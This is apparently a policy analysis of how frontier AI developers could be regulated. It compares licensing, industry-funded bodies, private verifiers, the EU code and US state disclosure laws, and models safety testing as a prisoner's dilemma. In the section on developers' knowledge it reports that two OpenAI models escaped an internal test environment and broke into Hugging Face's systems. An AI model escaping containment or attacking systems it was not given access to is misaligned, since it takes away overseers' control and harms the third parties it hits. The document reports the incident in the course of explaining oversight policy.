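The persuasion experiments give some support to the idea that AI can replace people. Hackenburg and colleagues think that campaigns, companies and states could use AI instead of the professional persuaders they now employ for text-based campaigns. But persuasion by text is a small part of governing. METR estimates that one model could complete software tasks lasting at least two working days, which is also far from enough to show that AI could replace a civil service or an army.

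A few companies control the best models, but none has a monopoly yet. The persuasion experiments used six models from four rival companies. One developer might pull far ahead if its AI began to do most of the work of building better AI, but its rivals could try the same. Competition would not remove the danger completely. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if every campaign could buy the same models, the developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A company could do this as well as spending money on elections, and voters might not notice.

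Governments can also influence technology companies without passing a law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that President Trump directly lobbied the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and that the company then reinstated its chief executive 11 days after he had resigned. This shows that a president can intervene informally in such a company, though lobbying a board about its chief executive involves far less control than commanding the company's AI. Senators have asked why Trump intervened.

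The last two steps are the weakest. People can still ignore a persuasive chatbot, platforms can block it, and opponents can use one too. Cheap AI might also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. American elections still worked as a check in November 2026, when voters gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, the incoming majority plans to investigate AI companies, the White House's ties to industry, and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance. Much more capable systems could still be dangerous. If a government could run its police and intelligence services with few human staff, investigators might have no witnesses to call.

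Existing bodies can deal with parts of the problem. Competition regulators can block a merger or challenge an exclusive deal, but a company that gets ahead through its own research may not break competition law. Courts can stop an unlawful order if somebody knows about it and can sue. Legislatures can demand documents. All of them need to know what to look for, and AI companies hold much of that information. Developers could disclose the instructions they give models on political topics, the government requests they receive, and who inside the company can use systems that the public cannot.

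US courts would probably reject, on free-speech grounds, a law that let an official decide how a model must treat each political party. Such an official could control political argument on a larger scale than any broadcaster ever has. A law requiring developers to disclose the instructions they give a model about politics would be easier to defend, although a developer might still claim that those instructions are protected editorial choices.

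### What would be left for a new AI authority?

Several of these tasks do not need a new regulator. UK AISI helped run the persuasion experiments without any regulatory powers, and California's attorney general can enforce the state's provenance rules. A new body would be more useful for finding out what happens inside AI companies, which election and competition authorities are poorly placed to do.

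The authority could require developers to report political misuse in a common format. Outsiders can read about the Iranian operation that OpenAI caught, but they cannot tell how many similar operations OpenAI or its competitors missed. The authority could also inspect models for hidden political instructions, including models that a company uses only internally. It would only have to decide whether a model behaves as its developer says it does, not which political claims are true.

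The authority could also watch for a company gaining a large lead in secret. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Legislators would have to protect the authority from the government in power, which could otherwise use its powers against companies whose models produced criticism of that government. Developers would mostly need to give the authority information. Their engineers could help set technical standards for watermarks, but there is little reason to let a company judge whether its own model is politically neutral.

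## Why would a regulator need the developers, and why would developers want a regulator?

A regulator would depend on AI developers for facts, because often only they know what their unreleased systems can do. Developers could gain from a regulator, since it could hold their competitors to the same safety rules. These two arguments support different kinds of cooperation.

### The argument from information

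The argument from what developers know has four steps:

1. To write and enforce good rules, a regulator has to know which AI systems exist, what they can do and how people use them.
2. Only the developer knows these things about a system it has not released.
3. Rules based on public information alone will therefore miss some dangerous systems.
4. So the regulator needs developers to cooperate.

Mostly, only developers know about unreleased systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines "internal deployment", a company's use of an AI system within its own organisation. Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors soon learn a good deal about a model that a company sells, but nothing about one that only its employees use. Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply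 with any request, and may let a model do things that no customer's chatbot can, such as changing the company's code or starting training runs.

Developers do not always know what their own systems are doing, and outsiders sometimes find out first. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But Hugging Face learned of the models only because they attacked it, and a regulator would want to know about such models before an attack.

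### The jurisdiction circle

A regulator can normally demand a company's records only if it has jurisdiction over the company. Whether it has jurisdiction over an AI developer may depend on how much computing power the developer used to train a system, what the system can do, and whether the developer has deployed it. For an internal system, the company holds all of these facts. Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator therefore can't demand the facts it needs to establish jurisdiction until it already has jurisdiction.

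The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, shows how a regulator can depend on developers to learn which companies it covers. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. But officials can't send a request to a company they don't know is covered. The bill would also ban companies from deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as giving outsiders access. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part, without officials finding out.

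Other laws deal with parts of the problem. The table gives Kwon and Casper's findings as of January 2026.

| Law or bill | What the regulator gets about internal systems | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; reports of serious incidents within 15 days | No register of developers; no independent check on the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same summaries; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers | The register does not list internal systems; no whistleblower protection; no independent check |
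| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level description of the company's safety process; reports of serious incidents; more documents on request | Detailed reports on a model are due only when the company puts it on the market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Code, training data and model weights on request | Officials must already know whom to ask |

A regulator can identify companies more easily than it can identify their systems. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to deal with only five to ten large companies. Officials could name most of them without a register. A legislature can also require companies to identify themselves, as tax law requires people to declare their income, and punish those that do not. Officials would find it much harder to know whether a registered company has told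 them about every important system it runs.

### Voluntary help or legal compulsion?

The argument from information shows that a regulator needs facts from developers, but not that it needs their willing cooperation. Voluntary disclosure would be least reliable for the most important facts, because a company with alarming test results has the strongest reason to keep them to itself. A legal duty to disclose is better, if the regulator can check what it receives.

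Regulators often cannot check a company's risk assessments at present, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of them but not the underlying test data or methods. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report between the quarterly summaries. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on internal code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model might be able to do much more, even though no single change seemed worth reporting. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could require the underlying data, or require a new assessment whenever a model gains a particular capability or starts a new kind of work.

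A regulator can use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, to get details that a summary leaves out. But officials have to know roughly what to ask for, and an employee may be the best person to tell them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something wrong may not qualify. Even protected employees have to recognise the danger and be willing to risk their careers, so a regulator should not rely on them alone. The tools work better together. Officials can learn what a company claims from its regular reports, find out from a whistleblower which claim is false, and obtain the evidence with a subpoena.

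Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Their methods and test results are valuable, and a competitor could get them through a leak from a regulator. Regulators of banks, nuclear power and medicines already handle information like this, but they have secure facilities and expert staff, which an AI regulator would also need.

Developers' willing cooperation is most useful to a regulator for learning facts it hasn't thought to demand. For example, an engineer may know that a standard test misses a model's most worrying ability. One way to learn such things is to place independent evaluators inside the company, with nearly the same access as employees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear plants. A company can accept evaluators voluntarily, but it can also send them away unless the law requires it to keep them.

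Developers' knowledge could also improve the wording of rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each require a large developer to review its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, but neither defines "extensive" use. Someone who knows how AI companies work could suggest a sensible definition, but a developer would benefit from one that excluded most of its systems. Regulators could instead set a limit on the total computing power a company spends running a model, which would be easier to check but might catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Officials could ask developers how they use their models, then choose between these options themselves.

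### The argument from competition

Developers' own reason for wanting a regulator comes from competition:

1. Thorough safety testing takes time, and a competitor that skips it can reach customers first.
2. Every company would be better off if they all tested than if none did.
3. Each company nevertheless gains by skipping tests, whatever the others do.
4. Companies cannot reliably hold one another to a promise to test.
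5. A regulator that punishes early release can make testing worthwhile for all of them.

A game with two companies, A and B, shows how this works. Each has a new model and can either test it fully or ship it early. In the table, the first number in each pair is what A gains and the second is what B gains. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B tests fully | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
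| **A ships early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by shipping early. If B ships early, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by shipping early. A does better by shipping early in both cases, and so does B. They both ship early and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the real companies' position the same way.

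Now suppose a regulator fines any company it catches shipping early. If the fine is F and the chance of detection is p, shipping early costs a company p × F on average.

- If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 − pF by shipping early.
- If B ships early, A gets 0 by testing and 1 − pF by shipping early.

In both cases, testing is A's better choice when pF is greater than 1, and the same is true for B. The fine has to be more than 2 if the regulator catches half of all violations, and more than 10 if it catches one in ten. The chance of detection depends largely on the regulator's staff and budget. Once both companies test, neither pays a fine and each gets 3 instead of 1, so even a completely selfish company could want this regulator.

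If the regulator has a probability q of wrongly fining a company that did test, the fine has to be larger, so that (p − q) × F is greater than 1. A regulator that catches half of all violations but also punishes a quarter of innocent companies needs a fine of more than 4 instead of 2. Secrecy is a bigger problem. If companies can profit from using untested models internally, where the regulator has less than a 1% chance of finding out, even a fine of 100 will not deter them. The competitive benefit of regulation therefore depends on the regulator being able to tell which companies tested their models.

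The game also shows why a company might support regulation in general but oppose a particular rule. The company would do best if the regulator restrained only its competitor, because its payoff would then be 4 instead of 3.

Real companies may care about testing more than the table assumes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "race to the top" in which good employees choose a company for its safety practices, and its competitors then copy those practices. In the game, a company would test without any threat of a fine if the good reputation it gained from testing were worth more than 1. Amodei thinks this effect is very strong, but he now wants legislation as well.

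### Why not simply promise?

Companies could try to solve the problem by agreeing to test. Real developers release models repeatedly, so if A breaks its promise, B can retaliate by shipping early from then on. The game above makes an agreement look hopeless because the companies play only once and have no chance to retaliate. Suppose each company values the next round at a fraction d of the current one. Keeping the promise is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is worth more whenever d is greater than one third, so two reasonably patient companies could cooperate without a regulator.

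But this works only if each company finds out when the others cheat, and companies know little about one another's internal systems. It also requires that no single round matter much more than the rest. Developers now worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. A company that expected this soon might think that a short lead would become permanent, and so would have little reason to fear retaliation.

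Past appeals to companies' restraint have achieved little. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory paused after the 2023 open letter, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow.

A firm agreement could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements. They condemn a few kinds automatically, however, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause in AI development would look a lot like one of these. Felstead compares three versions:

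- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because the companies have not agreed to anything.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still stop another company's work.
- The companies formally agree to pause together. This carries the most risk.

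A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, check on one another and punish cheating. But those measures would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. Arguing that the agreement made people safer might not help the companies. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is beneficial. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. An agreement only to share testing methods should be legally safer, since it need not delay any product.

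A statute would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidance on safety agreements, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging AI laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for slowing development, with independent verification. Such a framework could be effective, but a request from legislators does not protect the laboratories from an antitrust suit.

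### What developers asked for in 2026

Several developers asked the US government for binding rules during 2026. In June Amodei called for qualified outsiders to test models for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, and compared this to inspecting aircraft before they fly. OpenAI also published a framework that proposed strengthening CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework presents its obligations as a simple list, when some cannot work until others are in place.

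On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a regulator or for anyone to slow down yet. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

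Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety rules. On 12 September came the essay by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access to its work, much as employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
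2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Amodei, who is one of the competitors, made the argument from competition when he added that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it also covers companies that will not cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes the passage.

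By the end of November Amodei had proposed more specific rules. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait. The agency could also stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed unacceptable risks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Federal law would set minimum standards, and states could go further in many areas.

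Developers may also want a regulator because government restrictions are unpredictable without one. In June and July 2026 the Trump administration restricted several new models with few published rules. Nolan reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company might prefer a procedure it could plan for, even a strict one.

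Critics suspect that these calls serve established companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Companies' actions are better evidence of their sincerity than their essays. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new leading model for research on its successors. Meanwhile, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So a company can slow down alone, contrary to the simplest version of the game, but its competitors don't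 have to follow.

None of this requires developers to draft the law or run the official tests. Their political support may help a bill pass, and their proposals give legislators something to work from. But the law solves the competitive problem only if it also binds companies that opposed it.

### Would rivals abroad gain?

American regulation might slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

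The objection follows from the same game, with countries in place of companies. The US government can fine A and B, and so get both to test. But if a Chinese company then ships early, it can take the payoff of 4 and leave them with nothing, and no world authority can fine China. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, favours the option of halting AI development, but also accepts that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind.

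The objection applies more to some rules than to others. Registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection take some staff time but hardly delay a model. They would also meet most of the need described in the argument from information. Mandatory testing causes a longer delay, and a compulsory wait or a halt to training causes the longest.

The smaller the United States' lead over China, the riskier a delay becomes. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to matter. Amodei is less confident. Freedom Bunker reports his view that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a company builds two much more capable models a year, waits 60 to 90 days each time, and makes no progress while it waits. It would lose four to six months a year, and Chinese developers could close the gap in one to three years if they kept up their present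 pace. This is a worst case, because under Amodei's proposal the company's people and older models could continue their research during the wait. Even so, a delay that seems acceptable once may not be if it is repeated every year.

Some regulation could protect the American lead. Foreign governments have strong reasons to steal the best internal models, and Kwon and Casper note that competition discourages companies from spending the time and money needed to secure them. A rival that copies a model's weights gains most of what the developer gained by moving fast. Requiring better security would slow American companies slightly but make their work much harder to steal. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips, which would slow Chinese developers directly.

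The other reply is to seek restraint from China as well. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to further talks. A hotline could help them manage an accident, but it does not limit what either side builds or let either check on the other. Mutual suspicion is also strong. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

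Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Each country would regulate its own developers, requiring them to give notice of large training runs and eventually to accept inspections of their data centres. The agency would check that national regulators were doing this properly. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one because many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The incentive would weaken if China learned to make equally good chips.

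Barnett describes a stricter agreement in which countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let other countries verify compliance. He says it could fail because governments might hide chips in military sites, and because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Even at the slowest rate, a developer would need only about one twenty-seventh as much computing power after three years, so the limit would have to keep falling. Barnett would therefore also restrict some research, though compliance with those restrictions would be even harder to verify. Belfield expects institutions like these could take years or decades to build.

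Both plans depend on domestic regulation. Belfield's agency would have nothing to certify in a country without a national regulatory system, and Barnett notes that even a government that wants only to slow or redirect AI development must be able to monitor training within its borders. Without that ability, the United States could not show China that American companies were following an agreement, even if those companies were willing to follow it.

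## What forms could the regulator take, and what role does each give developers?

Governments can choose from at least five designs, which differ in who writes the rules, who tests the models, who can stop a release and who pays. Some give developers a much larger role than others.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using enough computing power to exceed every legal threshold described below. In January its engineers start using the model inside the company. In February its own tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs electricity grids and write programs to exploit them. The company adds filters to block such requests and plans to release the model on 1 April. It does not know that a determined user can get around the filters in an afternoon.

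### A licensing agency

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The agency could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit compliance. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one of several ways to enforce standards.

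A licensing agency would write the rules itself, probably after consulting developers. The developers' main job would be to supply evidence. They would run most of the tests, because they have the models and the staff, and the agency or outside experts would check the results. Taxpayers could fund the agency, or developers could pay fees, as drug makers do when the US Food and Drug Administration reviews a new medicine.

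The company in the example would need the agency's approval to release its model on 1 April, and the agency could refuse solely because it doubted the filters. If the company also needed a licence to train the model or use it internally, the agency could step in by February. If the licence covered only release, the engineers could use the model from January.

The agency could still approve the dangerous model by mistake if its staff read the company's test report but never attacked the filters themselves. It could withdraw the licence later, but if the company had published the model's weights, copies would stay in circulation. Licensing also delays every harmless model.

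### An industry-funded body under public supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for the American brokerage firms that fund it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and approves most of its rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. The journalists Eastland and Cook report that under his plan a board of independent technical experts would review models. AI companies would pay for the staff and computing power, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan.

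According to Eastland and Cook, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks on banks, would have a larger role in jointly setting safety standards. Part of the appeal was predictability, because developers had complained about the improvised restrictions of June and July. Open questions included how to fund the body, what kind of assessments it would make, and how the SEC would oversee companies that were not yet publicly traded.

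Developers would have a larger role in an industry-funded regulator like FINRA than under a licence. They would pay for the regulator, help write its rules, and might also have seats on its board. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them contribute a large share of its budget. Based on Belfield's estimate of how many companies a regulator would deal with, an AI body might have five to ten large members. If they paid equal shares, each would provide 10 to 20% of the budget.

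In the example, the body's experts might test the model in March and find the hole in the filters, but they may not be able to do anything about it. FINRA can put a broker out of business by expelling it, because federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to belong. No law requires AI developers to join such a body, so unless Congress made membership and testing compulsory, the company could ignore the experts and release its model on 1 April.

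### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a market in regulation. A government would decide what results it wanted and license private organisations to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these organisations, and the organisations would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise them and revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

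Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, also combined private certification with some protection in court.

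Fathom (2026), a non-profit organisation that promotes the verifier model, argues that AI changes faster than any law can, so a statute should set a goal and leave the testing methods to competing verifiers. But governments cannot easily measure whether verifiers have met the goal. With self-driving cars, a government could set a maximum crash rate and drop the verifiers whose clients exceeded it. It cannot judge verifiers by AI catastrophes in the same way, because a bad verifier and a good one may both have a perfect record until the first catastrophe.

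The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would place developers in three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
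| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

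A company has to pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. Unless its affiliates had enough revenue, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no auditor and no regular reports on internal use. Such a company might be building a very powerful system solely for its own use. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even though developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing power.

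The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verifier judges whether that framework is adequate by deciding whether the company has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime on its own or escaped control in that incident.

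The company pays the verifier and must give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier sends each report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The company then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether the response is adequate. A company that refuses access or fails to answer could pay up to $1 million a day. Injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

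Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then order a suspension. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings. The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, but it cannot go to court until the order is final, except on constitutional claims. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

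In the example, the verifier could see the test results in February, while only employees were using the model. If the verifier also broke the filters, it could alert the Secretary, who might issue a provisional order on 14 February. That order would expire on 31 March, the day before the planned release, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. The company's revenue is about $55 million a day, and the fine for ignoring the order would be less than a fifth of that, so the threat of prison would probably matter more.

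The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act only if a catastrophe is "imminent". The company would argue that its filters made an attack unlikely, and if the Secretary agreed, the Secretary could not act even if the verifier objected. The verifier can recommend better filters but cannot require them. Fathom supports the bill but wants it changed so that officials could make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is close.

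The bill would also make the emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but it could still use them for other reasons.

### A public regulator with a code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets out the main duties, and a voluntary code gives the details. Independent experts drafted the code with help from industry and others. The stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report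 serious incidents.

Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while others must convince the Commission in some other way. Signatories submit a detailed report on a model's risks by the time they release the model, or up to 15 working days later if they send an interim report first. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

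Developers do most of the testing at their own expense. The Commission's taxpayer-funded AI Office supervises them. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model's source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3% would be $600 million.

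The Commission would probably know before April that the model existed, but the company would not need its approval to release it. Officials might not receive the detailed risk report until the day of release or later, and would need time to evaluate the filters. They could force the model off the European market, but probably some weeks after criminals had begun to use it. Removing it would only partly protect Europe, because an attacker outside Europe could still use the model against a European power grid.

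### Disclosure and incident-reporting laws

American states have gone furthest in adopting the mildest design. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model at release. Illinois legislators passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, in May 2026.

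The legislature decides what a company must disclose, but the company writes the framework and so chooses most of the safety rules it has to follow. It also runs and pays for its own tests. SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and under the RAISE Act the limit rises to $3 million after a first violation. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

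Neither California nor New York could block the release of the model in the example. California officials might read about its abilities in a confidential summary in the spring, but SB 53 does not require their approval before a release. Grid operators could learn of the danger from the company's public report on 1 April, at the same time as potential attackers. If the company had promised in its framework not to release such a model without strong filters, the attorney general could sue it for breaking the promise and seek a maximum penalty per violation equal to about 26 minutes of the company's revenue.

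Disclosure could still change what the company does. Managers who know that customers, journalists and insurers will read the test results may wait until the filters are stronger. A disclosure law also costs little and builds up the records that a stricter regulator would need later.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Who pays | When it could stop the model in the example |
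|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | The agency | Developer, with checks by the agency or outside experts | The agency, by refusing a licence | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Before release; earlier if training or internal use needs a licence |
| Industry-funded body | The body and its members, under a public agency | The body's experts | Nobody, unless a statute makes approval compulsory | Developers | Before release, if such a statute existed |
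| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Congress and the Commerce Department; verifiers choose the methods | Developer and verifier | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Developers pay verifiers; taxpayers pay most supervision | During internal use in February |
| Public regulator with a code (EU) | Legislators; experts draft the code with industry | Developer; the Commission can test too | The Commission, within the EU | Developers pay for tests; taxpayers pay for supervision | Probably some weeks after release |
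| Disclosure laws (states) | Legislators; each developer writes its own framework | Developer | Nobody | Developers, apart from a small public office | Never |

These designs can be combined. The FRONTIER Act already adds private verifiers and an emergency power to a disclosure law. A country could also require licenses only for the few models that fail an outside test, which would spare harmless models most of the delay.

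### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan began with a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page discussion draft, which they released on 4 June 2026, also covered school courses, research on jobs and AI-assisted fraud. They argued in a joint article that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

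The draft would have applied to companies that had trained the most powerful models and earned over $500 million a year. They would have needed a licensed auditor's check every six months and faced fines of up to $1 million a day. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have overseen them with a budget of $300 million over three years. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. The federal duties and the limit on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

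That exchange divided people who wanted regulation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping limits on state law made it do more harm than good. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. They expected technology companies to use the provision to get state laws struck down in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

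The sponsors then split the draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee had approved 11 bills by September, but none had reached a vote of the full House.

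In response to seven weeks of comments, the sponsors created the three tiers, made the new under secretary the overseer instead of CAISI, and narrowed the limits on state law. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. The June draft protected employees who reported dangers, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not. Since the bill does not stop states from passing their own protections, SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably remain in force.

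### The dispute over preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can set either a federal ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rule, or a federal floor, which displaces only weaker state rules. If Congress required companies to report an incident within 72 hours and a state required a report within 24, the state rule would be void under a ceiling but would stand under a floor.

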